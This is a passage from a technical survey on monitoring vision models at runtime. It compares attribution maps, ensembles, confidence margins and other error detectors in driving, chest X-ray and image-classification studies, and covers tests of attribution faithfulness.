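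Stocco and colleagues summarised these results with $F_3$, the $F_\beta$ score with $\beta = 3$, which gives recall far more weight than precision. A monitor that catches every failure but raises three false alarms for each correct alarm would still score 77%. Averaged over all conditions and warning times, ThirdEye scored 85% and SelfOracle 57%.

Two of ThirdEye's inventors later compared it with a simpler idea in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024). The team trained many copies of DAVE-2 from different random starting weights, ran them all on the same frame, and used the variance of their steering angles as an uncertainty score. If five copies output 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, the variance is 0.004. If they output −3, 0, 2, 5 and 6 degrees, the average is still 2 degrees but the variance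 is 10.8. The team also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network repeatedly with a few random neurons switched off each time.

They tested these methods on 265 failures from the earlier simulations. The table gives the results in percent, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Monitor | $F_3$, extreme weather and darkness | $F_3$, milder weather | $F_3$, damaged networks | $F_3$, average | Precision | Recall |
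|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 78 | 94 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 | 37 | 92 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 | 60 | 79 |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 | 24 | 88 |

The ensembles were also much faster than ThirdEye. On a CPU, five models took 2.5 milliseconds per image and 50 models took 17.7. Grewal and colleagues report that ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles, but they don't give the ensemble's size. ThirdEye would take about a quarter of a second per image if they meant five models and nearly two seconds if they meant 50. Much of that time probably goes to SmoothGrad's 20 repetitions, so a monitor using a single gradient map could be much faster.

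The comparison was not entirely even. ThirdEye and SelfOracle used the original driving networks, while the ensembles used newly trained ones, and the researchers kept only networks that could drive several laps without a mistake. They also gave each method the threshold that worked best on the test itself. At those thresholds, the expected false-alarm rate in normal driving was 5% for ThirdEye, 1% for SelfOracle and dropout, and 0.1% for the ensembles. Choosing thresholds this way makes every method look better, but the ensembles and dropout had more chances to score well. The team tried 30 ensembles and dozens of dropout settings, and only one version each of ThirdEye and SelfOracle. The test included only three sunny laps of normal driving, too few to show how often an ensemble would raise false alarms over months on the road.

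Small choices in the evaluation also had large effects. In extreme weather and darkness, SelfOracle's $F_3$ rose from 33% in 2022 to 92% in 2024, after Grewal and colleagues matched the time windows to each recording's frame rate and made the threshold stricter. ThirdEye's fell from 80% to 66%. It is therefore still unclear which of the two monitors is better. The ensembles' lead over ThirdEye is more convincing, because even an ensemble of five models beat it by at least nine points in each type of test.

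ThirdEye might still add something to an ensemble, even though it lost to one. In the tests with damaged networks, ThirdEye warned of 91% of failures three seconds ahead and the 50-model ensemble warned of 81%, so for at least 10% of all failures, only ThirdEye gave a warning at that point. This may be because ThirdEye took its maps from the damaged network that was steering, while the ensemble apparently consisted only of sound networks. But ThirdEye's precision was 41% and the ensemble's was 94%, and the ensemble might have caught the same failures with a lower threshold.

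None of these studies combined the two signals. Grewal and colleagues considered adding ThirdEye to dropout, but expected no advantage over an ensemble because the combination would need more computation. The extra computation is a fair objection, but it doesn't show which failures the combination would catch.

### Chest X-rays at a new hospital

In a November 2026 study, Chapagai and colleagues did combine the signals. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a transformer, ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH and from hospitals in two countries. For each X-ray, each model decided whether up to 12 findings were present, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, which gave 303,768 decisions per model. About half to two thirds of the decisions that a finding was present, which the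 researchers call flags, were wrong.

| Hospital | X-rays | Origin of the labels | Wrong flags, DenseNet | Wrong flags, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 21,834 | Extracted from radiology reports | 64% | 66% |
| Stanford Hospital | 720 | Consensus of three or five radiologists | 47% | 49% |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi | 3,000 | Consensus of five radiologists | 57% | 63% |

The map score, called anatomical enrichment, measures how strongly the attribution concentrates on the chest. Software outlines a region $R$ around the lungs and heart and computes

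$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside } R}{\text{share of the image that } R \text{ covers}}$$

If the region covers half the image and receives 80% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.6. A uniform map gives 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. The region is a sensible choice because it contained 96 to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal.

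As the measure of confidence, the researchers used the decision margin. This is the distance between the model's probability $p$ and the threshold $t$ above which it reports the finding, with both converted to log-odds:

$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $t = 0.3$, the margin is 0.41 + 0.85, or about 1.25. A margin near zero means the decision was close.

They also measured how much the prediction changed when they mirrored the X-ray. On half of the NIH test patients, they fitted one logistic model that predicts errors from the margin and this mirror test, and another that adds enrichment. They compared the two models on the remaining NIH patients and at the other hospitals, with the hypothesis and the measure of success fixed in advance. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing correct flags from wrong ones.

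| Model and hospital | Enrichment alone | Margin alone | Margin and mirror test | With enrichment added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.616 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.646 | −0.023 |
| ViT, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 | +0.000 |
| ViT, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.005 |
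| ViT, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.002 |

The 95% confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 in all six cases, so adding the map would correctly rank at most about one more random pair of flags in every hundred. Because the samples are large and the intervals narrow, this is much stronger evidence that the map adds little than a failure to find an effect would be.

Adding the attribution map made error detection for DenseNet worse in Hanoi. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for the other signals, so the logistic model gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right. Refitting the model with Hanoi labels made the weight positive, but the gain was only 0.009, with an interval that included zero. LIME and SHAP, two other attribution methods, also did better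 in Hanoi than at the NIH.

A change in the mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. At the NIH, DenseNet's flags for an enlarged heart had a median enrichment of 1.94, while those for infiltration (hazy patches in the lung) had a median of 1.44. If a hospital has many correct heart flags and many wrong infiltration flags, enrichment will seem to predict correctness even if it does not predict it within any single finding. Chapagai and colleagues checked this by computing the AUROC within each finding. For DenseNet, the median was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both close to chance.

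The mathematics of DenseNet explains part of the failure. The network averages its last feature maps over all positions and feeds the averages into a single linear layer. With such a design, the map $M_c$ for a finding $c$, before Grad-CAM removes negative values, satisfies

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

where $H \times W$ is the size of the map, $z_c$ the logit and $b_c$ a constant. DenseNet's map has 10 by 10 cells, so if $z_c - b_c$ is 2, the cells sum to 200 wherever the high values lie. The total strength of the map therefore repeats the logit, and only the distribution over positions can be new.

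Enrichment measures that distribution, and for flags it was almost uncorrelated with the margin. So the map contained information that confidence did not, but that information had little to do with whether the flag was right. A confident wrong flag also comes from strong evidence, usually in the chest too.

Enrichment helped with missed findings, but only after the researchers refitted the logistic models with labels from the new hospital. At Stanford it raised the AUROC by 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for ViT, and in Hanoi by 0.024 for DenseNet. Without refitting, the gain was never above 0.008. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than findings that were truly absent, perhaps because the model had detected real evidence, but not quite enough to reach the threshold. These analyses were exploratory and need confirmation.

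Chapagai and colleagues suggest using local labels to set the thresholds instead. At Stanford, DenseNet still ranked X-rays fairly well by how likely they were to show oedema (fluid in the lungs), with an AUROC of 0.83. But with the threshold from the NIH, it detected under 1% of the cases, compared with 42% at the NIH. Sorting flags by margin also worked without any refitting. In Hanoi, keeping the half of DenseNet's flags with the largest margins reduced the share of wrong ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50%.

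The study examined only one feature of the maps, their enrichment, which is the same whether a map highlights the right or the wrong part of the lung. Other features, such as disagreement between attribution methods, might do better. The labels extracted from NIH reports also contain mistakes, so some flags counted as wrong there were probably right. Such mistakes cannot explain the results at the other hospitals, where radiologists had agreed on the labels.

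### When a second signal adds something

Work on ordinary photographs helps explain why few measures add useful information to confidence. Kalita and Singh studied perturbation consistency, which is not an attribution method but is also meant to supplement confidence. Software alters each image slightly in six ways, including rotating it by two degrees and blurring it lightly, and records how often the predicted class stays the same and how much the confidence changes. Intuitively, a prediction that changes under such small alterations should not be trusted.

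But whether a prediction changes depends heavily on how close the decision was. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest logits and $\Delta$ the vector of changes in all the logits. If the predicted class changes, then

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

If the logits are 4, 2 and 1, the top two differ by 2, so an alteration must move the logits by at least $2/\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, to produce a tie. The smallest such movement lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1. The gap is already visible in the original output, so consistency can add information only if the logits tend to move further for wrong answers than for right ones that started with the same logits. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar gaps, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, hardly better than chance.

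Their other results on unaltered images agree with this. For pretrained convolutional networks with a newly trained last layer, the consistency score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.819, against 0.876 for the confidence baseline, and took 8 to 15 times as long. Adding the stability measures to confidence and the logit gap changed the AUROC by at most 0.001. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, where a second signal would be most useful, the share of surviving predictions detected errors no better than chance.

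Engineers can also use the inequality to certify new images as stable without altering them. They first measure $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$ for the most disruptive alteration of each image in an unlabelled calibration set and choose a high threshold, such as the value that only about 5% of the images exceed. They then certify a new image if its gap is above this threshold. If new images come from the same source as the calibration set, the chance that an image is certified and still changes class is at most 5%. The bound held in all 84 of Kalita and Singh's runs. A certified answer can still be wrong, because the bound guarantees only stability.

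Consistency added information where the original confidence was unreliable. It detected errors better than the logit gap on images with added noise, but not on images changed in other ways. It also separated clean images from attacked ones. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 of its range, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83. The confidence baseline had an AUROC of 0.37 because the model was usually more confident about the attacked images. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but the attack then succeeds much less often.

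Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for signs of error inside the network. Just before its last layer, the transformer ViT-B/16 represents an image as 768 numbers. Confidence is a single number computed from them, so near any given image it changes along only one direction. Small movements in the other 767 directions barely affect it, and one of those directions might contain a sign of error.

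Most distance-based detectors measure how well an image fits its class, which the last layer has already used to compute the confidence. In Shin and Kim's experiments, measuring distance to images of the predicted class instead of to all images improved the AUROC by 5.6 points when the detector was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with confidence. They call this conditional redundancy.

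Their own detector, CANARY, tries to remove the redundant part first:

1. It finds the 512 directions in which the representations of correctly classified training images vary most, and discards them.
2. In the directions that remain, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class.
3. It converts both this distance and the confidence into percentiles among correct validation decisions, so that a low value means an unusual one.
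4. It combines the percentiles $s_r$ (from the distance) and $s_m$ (from the confidence) into $S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$, with a weight $w$ chosen on ordinary validation images.

An unusually large distance can lower the rank of a confident prediction. With $w = 0.8$ and a confidence percentile of 0.8, $S$ is −0.22 if the distance percentile $s_r$ is also 0.8. If the distance is so large that $s_r$ is 0.1, $S$ falls to −0.64, close to the −0.69 of an image with both percentiles at 0.5.

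The gains were small but consistent. Shin and Kim tested five networks, each on 77 sets of altered or unusual images. CANARY's AUROC was at least as high as that of confidence alone in 379 of the 385 combinations, and at most 0.0002 lower in the other six. The average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT-B/16, and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4, the network whose confidence predicted its errors least well. The largest improvements came on naturally unusual images. For Swin-B, another transformer, AUROC rose from 0.820 to 0.839 on a collection of artistic renditions.

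Shin and Kim call this pattern the headroom law: the worse confidence is at detecting errors, the more a second signal can add. Differences between architectures could have produced the pattern, so they compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning. The version whose confidence detected errors better gained 0.08 points, and the other gained 0.42. This supports the headroom explanation, although the law is an observation about nine networks and has not been proved. Engineers can use it to roughly forecast how much a second signal could add, because they can measure how well confidence detects errors on ordinary validation images before deployment.

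CANARY also shows why a weak detector may be worth keeping. On ViT-B/16, its distance score alone had an AUROC of 0.747 on ordinary images, against 0.878 for confidence, yet combining the two did slightly better than confidence alone. CANARY added about 50 microseconds of computation per image, far less than most attribution maps need, so an attribution score would have to improve on this combination too.

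### Where attributions could still help

Manipulated inputs are the most promising case for attributions, because an attacker can make the model confident. Backdoor triggers are usually designed to do this. Attribution scores should therefore be compared with other checks for manipulation, such as STRIP or perturbation consistency, which take less compute. To be worth using, an attribution score would have to catch attacks that these methods miss, or help engineers find the trigger afterwards.

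GAIA and the prototypes of Dreyer and colleagues detect unfamiliar inputs better than the confidence baseline on some networks, so attributions can contain information that confidence lacks. Researchers would still have to test whether attributions add anything to the best detectors that don't use them.

Attribution maps could also be more practical than ensembles for large models. A DAVE-2 network takes up only 4.7 megabytes, so running five or even 50 copies is easy. Five copies of a very large vision model would need five times the memory and computation, and someone would have to train them all. A simple gradient map would need much less memory and computation. It might be worth having if it recovered even part of an ensemble's advantage over a single model's confidence, but the driving experiments used models too small to test this.

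For ordinary errors, the X-ray results suggest testing a map score separately for each class, using some labels from the site where the model will be used. Otherwise, a different mix of cases can make a useless score look informative or reverse its meaning. The headroom law suggests starting with models whose confidence predicts their errors poorly.

All these experiments tested for wrong answers or for the car leaving the road. They did not test whether a correct answer was based on the wrong evidence, which is the kind of abnormal decision that attribution maps seem best suited to reveal. If a model correctly recognised a horse from the photo's source tag and a score flagged that decision, such experiments would count the flag as a false alarm.

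A suitable test would need different labels, which record whether each decision depended on a spurious feature. Researchers could create them by removing a suspected spurious feature from each image, running the model again and marking the original decision as dependent on that feature if the output changed substantially. They could then measure whether the attribution map predicts this dependence better than confidence does, and whether it improves the prediction when confidence is already known. A monitor could run the removal itself for features engineers already suspect, so the maps would be most valuable for spurious features nobody has thought of.

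## When the map looks normal and the decision is not

The alarm depends on three premises. The hardest to check is that an attribution map reflects what the model used, because nobody knows what a large network used to classify an ordinary photograph. Researchers therefore train a network with a deliberate fault, or replace part of an image and measure the effect on the output, and then check whether the map matches the known fault or the measured effect.

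### Faults planted on purpose

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 attribution methods on faults planted in the training data, the weights and the test images. Most of the tests used a small convolutional network that told birds from dogs with 94% accuracy.

To create a shortcut, the researchers pasted every bird onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures classified bare backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the shortcut. The researchers compared its attribution maps with an ideal map that puts all the attribution on the background. They measured the match with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored under 0.08. In another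 comparison all 15 scored at least 0.78, but high scores were easier to get because the researchers built the ideal map partly from each method's own map of the bare background. Most methods can apparently reveal a shortcut that fills much of the picture.

Wrong training labels were harder to see. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared two maps of the same image, one from a network trained with its correct label and one from a network trained with the wrong label. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method. The maps can be faithful and still be this similar, because a map shows where the evidence is, not whether it supports the right answer. A network that has learned to call a certain bird "dog" may still use the bird as its evidence.

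To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers used pictures of clothes and compared maps from a network trained on clothes with maps from networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. With plain gradients, the SSIM was 0.57 to 0.70, so a person would see a moderate resemblance. But the rank correlation was about zero, which means the two maps ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders. Software might therefore detect a difference that people miss, but someone would first have to check that two networks trained on the same clothes don't also disagree about the ranking.

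The simplest check of whether a map is faithful is to randomize the model's weights. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. A faithful map should change as soon as the top layer is random, because the network can no longer classify anything. Maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes back only positive values, hardly changed. Neither did those from several related methods, including one set of LRP rules. Such maps cannot reveal a fault in the upper layers, so anyone who builds a monitor on LRP should run this test on the exact rules the monitor uses.

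In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw predictions and maps and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model and 2 or 3 for the model with the background shortcut, depending on the attribution method. Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended it. Participants firmly rejected the models with wrong labels or random weights, but mainly because of the predictions.

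### When nobody knows the shortcut

The researchers in the background experiment knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the more realistic case of an engineer who does not. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images, for example to X-rays of children's hands. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they took images that it did not assign to that class, added the artefact and measured the share that it then assigned to the class. They classified a model as a shortcut model if this share was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for all three artefacts.

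They then compared maps from the two kinds of model:

- On images with the artefact, the shortcut model's map should highlight it. The methods mostly passed this test for tags and stripes, but did worse on blur.
- On images without the artefact, the two models' maps should differ, or an engineer who has only ordinary images will notice nothing. The methods could not reliably reveal the shortcut this way.
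- On images with the artefact, a normal model's map should not highlight it. It sometimes did, even though adding the tag hardly ever changed that model's answer.

In a study with 200 participants, no kind of explanation helped people recognise models that rely on shortcuts unless they knew about the possible shortcuts beforehand. Even with that knowledge, SmoothGrad maps did not help. The only method that helped was one that tests for named concepts, and it worked only when the artefacts were visible.

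A small experiment in a set of lecture notes shows how a map can be right about a model and still say little about one decision. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a network to tell cats from automobiles, with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every automobile picture. The square covers 2.4% of the image. Birchfield then recorded how often the highest point of each map fell inside that area:

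| Network and test images | Accuracy | Gradient map peaks there | Grad-CAM peaks there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network, marked images | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut network, marked images | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut network, clean images | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

Birchfield counts the 92% in Grad-CAM's favour because the map shows the shortcut even when the marker is absent. That is correct for an audit of the whole network. The corner matters to this network even when it is empty, since adding the marker there raises accuracy from 63% to 98%. But a runtime monitor has to judge single decisions, and the map peaks in the same place with or without the marker. If engineers had set the normal range using this network's own maps, a peak in the corner would also count as normal.

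### An audit of 24 abnormal networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested a wider range of faults and replaced the human viewer with a score. They trained 12 reference networks, all ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting point, and collected 24 abnormal ones. For an image $x$, let $z$ be the map from the network under test, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the maps from the $n = 12$ reference networks, and $d$ a measure of how different two pictures look. The anomaly score is

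$$A(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

If the reference maps differ from one another by 0.20 on average and the new map differs from them by 0.30, the score is 1.5. A network counted as detected if its average score over 50 ordinary images was higher than that of every reference network.

The researchers also asked whether the score could pick out the images on which a network behaves abnormally, such as those with a trigger. For this they used 40 abnormal and 40 normal images per network, so an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6 is indistinguishable from chance. These are the results for two of the four attribution methods:

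| Fault | Networks | Detected, Integrated Gradients | Detected, Grad-CAM | AUROC per image, Integrated Gradients | AUROC per image, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual training that mostly lowers accuracy | 10 | 10 | 9 | not tested | not tested |
| Backdoor | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Class number printed on training images | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.42–0.85 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Training on blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
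| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.58–0.81 |

The methods detected faults that ordinary accuracy tests would mostly have caught too. Backdoored networks behave normally until a trigger appears, so their maps of ordinary images often looked normal. When an image contained the trigger, its map changed so much that the score almost always flagged it. This agrees with the results of MISA and SentiNet, although half of the backdoors were made by poisoning 30 to 50% of the training images, which makes them easier to find.

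The images with printed class numbers are the closest match to the horse pictures with source tags. Integrated Gradients separated them from images without the number fairly well for three of the four networks, but Grad-CAM did no better than chance on any of the four. So a monitor based on Grad-CAM could miss an obvious shortcut that another method would partly reveal.

The clearest cases of a normal map with an abnormal decision came from networks trained without a particular class, such as backpacks. Each network therefore misclassified every image of its missing class. Yet for backpacks and academic gowns, neither method's score separated these images from the ones the network could classify. Grad-CAM did clearly better than chance only for Welsh springer spaniels.

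Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes. A deployed monitor would also rarely have 12 defect-free copies of the network for comparison. If it did, engineers could check whether the copies gave the same answer as the network, without any maps.

### One map, two answers

A network that was never trained on backpacks must give a backpack some other label, and the map explains that label. If that map highlights the same pixels as a map for the right label would, it will not reveal the error.

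Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how often this happens. For each image, they computed one map for the network's top-ranked class and one for its second-ranked class, and kept the top 5% of pixels in each. Two random selections of that size would share about 5% of their pixels. By their lenient standard, a method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

Grad-CAM failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt, three of four networks trained on ImageNet. For ResNet-50 and VGG-19 the p-value was close to 1, which in this one-sided test means that the overlap was mostly above half. On DenseNet-201, Grad-CAM passed with maps from the last convolutional layer but failed with maps from the normalisation layer at the end of the network. An engineer could therefore get a class-specific map or a nearly generic one from the same network, depending on the choice of layer,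 which many people leave at its default.

Some overlap is legitimate. A network's two best guesses are often similar, and a terrier and a poodle share most of the evidence for "dog". The researchers' own method, CASE, tries to remove this shared part. It takes the gradient $\gamma$ for the chosen class and the average gradient $\bar\gamma$ for the three classes that the network most often confuses with it, and subtracts the component they have in common:

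$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\langle\gamma, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

With $\gamma = (3, 1)$ and $\bar\gamma = (2, 0)$, the result is $(0, 1)$. The larger part of the gradient is shared, and only the smaller part distinguishes the class. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks.

However, CASE did not find pixels that mattered more to the prediction. Removing the 5% of pixels ranked highest by each method lowered ResNet-50's confidence by an average of 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, a difference that was not significant. On VGG-19, three of the five older methods differed significantly from CASE, and two of those three produced larger drops. Removing pixels is a common test of faithfulness, but a map can pass it by highlighting the whole object, which supports both the right answer and the wrong one.

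### Detecting damage without pointing at it

A model can also make good decisions while its most convenient map points somewhere else. Lee (2026), in *Deciding Without Pointing*, studied Clef-flash, a model that answers a question about an image with a probability for each option. It consists of a large multimodal network, the backbone, and a small head that computes the answer. Lee asked it whether photographs of industrial products showed any damage. (The anomalies here are in the products, so a decision that finds one is a correct decision.)

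On MVTec AD, a standard collection of such photographs, the model separated damaged from intact products with an AUROC of 0.924. Lee then tested whether the head's attention marked the damage by using it to separate damaged pixels from the rest of the same picture. The AUROC was 0.391, worse than chance, while a fixed map that always highlights the centre reached 0.760. The head's attention to the image had almost no effect on the answer. When Lee hid the entire image from the head, no decision changed at the default threshold, because the backbone had already passed on what the head needed in a few summary vectors.

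The backbone's attention looked much better, with an AUROC of 0.863, but this score depended on the question. When Lee asked instead whether the image was in colour, the AUROC fell to 0.613 with the inspection context kept and to 0.314 without it.

Lee also tested which parts of a picture the decision depended on. Software divided each picture into 64 blocks and replaced some of them with the matching blocks from a photograph of an intact product. Replacing all the damaged blocks reversed 76.2% of the decisions that had reported damage. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen undamaged blocks reversed 3.4%. So the decisions depended on the damage, at least in these pictures. The effect of replacing a single block varied a lot between products, and for two of the 15 it was the opposite of what was expected.

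If the backbone's attention were faithful, replacing the blocks it highlighted most would change the output most. The rank correlation between a block's attention and the effect of replacing it was only 0.030. Lee also retrained the head so that its attention marked the damage. This raised the AUROC to 0.896, but the correlation with the effect on the output was 0.002. The low correlations may be partly due to noise, since most blocks contain no damage and replacing them should change little. Still, a map's agreement with what an expert would point at is poor evidence of what the model used. The study covers only raw attention in one family of models, and gradient-based maps might do better.

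### A limit for complete and linear methods

These failures might seem to call for a better attribution method, but some of the most principled methods have a limit that no refinement can remove. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved it for methods that are complete and linear, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A complete method's scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity matters for models that add up separate functions of their features, $F(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$. For such a model, both methods give

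$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$$

where $x'_i$ is the baseline value. The score depends only on the two endpoints.

Suppose a feature has the value 2 and its baseline is 0. Here are three possible functions:

| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 2 | Score | Effect of slightly raising the feature above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output rises |
| Rises to 2 at the halfway point, then stays flat | 0 | 2 | 2 | None |
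| Rises to 3 at the halfway point, then falls | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output falls |

The score is 2 in every case, so an engineer can't use it to work out whether a small change to the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The theorem turns this into a statement about tests. Suppose somebody wants to know whether a model depends on a feature near a given input, and decides by looking at the attributions alone. The test's sensitivity is the chance of a correct "yes" and its specificity the chance of a correct "no", each for the least favourable model. Then

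$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Guessing does as well. Somebody who says "yes" 30% of the time without looking has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.

The result rests on two main assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that agree near the input but differ further away, or the reverse. Neural networks meet this condition, since ReLU networks can produce all three functions in the table. Second, the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the question is about. A black image is usually far from any slightly altered version of a photograph, so this holds in practice.

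The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients because they are not complete, and they directly measure how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Grad-CAM and attention rollout are not complete either, but that doesn't make them reliable. The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might still be informative for a particular trained network. In image experiments, though, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods it covers performed close to random guessing. They recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can work better than more complex attribution methods.

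Attribution maps can also be manipulated on purpose, so a normal-looking map is weaker evidence wherever somebody has a reason to deceive the monitor.

### An alarm does not need a faithful map

A monitor could still work. A map depends on the image and the network's internal state, so if abnormal decisions change that state, the map may change too, whether or not it correctly explains the decision. Suppose the map's highest point lies near the image border in 60% of abnormal decisions and 5% of normal ones. An alarm based on this would catch 60% of the abnormal decisions with a false-alarm rate of 5%, even if the border had no influence on the output.

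In general, let $P$ be the distribution of maps for normal decisions and $Q$ the distribution for abnormal ones. With equal numbers of both, the best possible detector is right with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of maps. If the border were the best clue available, TV would be 0.55 and the detector would be right 77.5% of the time. Faithfulness does not appear in the formula. The impossibility theorem is no obstacle either. It says that very different models can have the same attributions, whereas a monitor compares many decisions by one model.

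Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, in response to the 2022 results of Adebayo and colleagues. They trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones for each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and noise) on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier on the maps of 70 models of each kind to predict, from a single map, whether a new model used the shortcut. Its accuracy was 80% for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise, compared with 50% for guessing. Even on images of the affected class without the artefact, its accuracy was 84 to 90%. The maps evidently contained information about the shortcut that people often could not see.

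This is a good argument for using software to analyze the maps. It is weaker for unknown shortcuts, because the classifier was trained on 70 models that had the same shortcut it later had to detect. An engineer who could supply those examples would already know about the shortcut.

All unfaithful maps share this weakness. If a map reflects what the model used, engineers have a reason to expect that a new kind of wrong evidence will change it. If it doesn't, they know only that the map changed for the faults they tested, and results can vary greatly between faults. In Denain and Steinhardt's experiments, the same Grad-CAM score was nearly perfect on triggers and useless on printed class numbers.

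### What an unfaithful map costs in a repair

A difference between maps is not enough for a repair, which depends on the assumption that changing a particular region, feature or weight will change the decision. An unfaithful map can be wrong in several ways about what causes the decision.

An attribution map can highlight a harmless feature. In the 2022 study, maps for the normal models sometimes highlighted the hospital tag, though the tag hardly affected the models' answers. An engineer who trusted those maps would try to repair a defect that did not exist, and would risk causing regressions.

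The map can also miss the cause of a decision. In tests on a ResNet-50 with a backdoor, Subramanya and colleagues covered the part of each image where the map was highest, and the trigger worked as well as before. A monitor might still have correctly flagged those images for another reason, but the repair would have failed.

When a map is nearly the same for every class, suppressing the region it highlights may not correct a wrong prediction. Suppose a model gives the wrong class a logit of 6 and the right class 5, and the highlighted region contributes 4 to each. Suppressing that region leaves logits of 2 and 1, so the answer is still wrong and the model is less confident. The useful target is whatever produces the difference of 1, which may lie outside the highlighted region.

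A classifier like that of Cardozo and colleagues may also flag a shortcut without indicating what it is. The alarm could justify sending the image to a person or taking the model out of service, but nobody could tell from it what to remove.

After an alarm, engineers can test whether the suspected region or feature affected the decision. They replace it, run the model again, and compare the effect with that of replacing random parts of the same size, as Lee did with the damaged blocks and DeGrave and colleagues did with the X-ray markers. They have to choose the replacement carefully. On 150 of Lee's pictures, the measured effects located the damage with an AUROC of 0.63 when the new content came from an intact product, but only 0.52 when software blurred the block and 0.51 when it filled the block in from its surroundings. Testing all 64 blocks took about 40 seconds per image, compared with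 0.6 seconds for the decision. That is far too slow for every image from a camera, but practical for the few that someone plans to base a repair on.

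## Correcting a decision during inference

Engineers who know what caused an abnormal decision can try to correct it without changing the model's weights. They can repair the image before it enters the model, or change the model's internal state while it processes the image. Changing the internal state is a hot-fix, a term from software engineering for repairing a program while it runs. Because the weights stay the same in both cases, engineers can switch the repair off at any time and, in principle, apply it only to the images that need it.

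### Replacing attention columns

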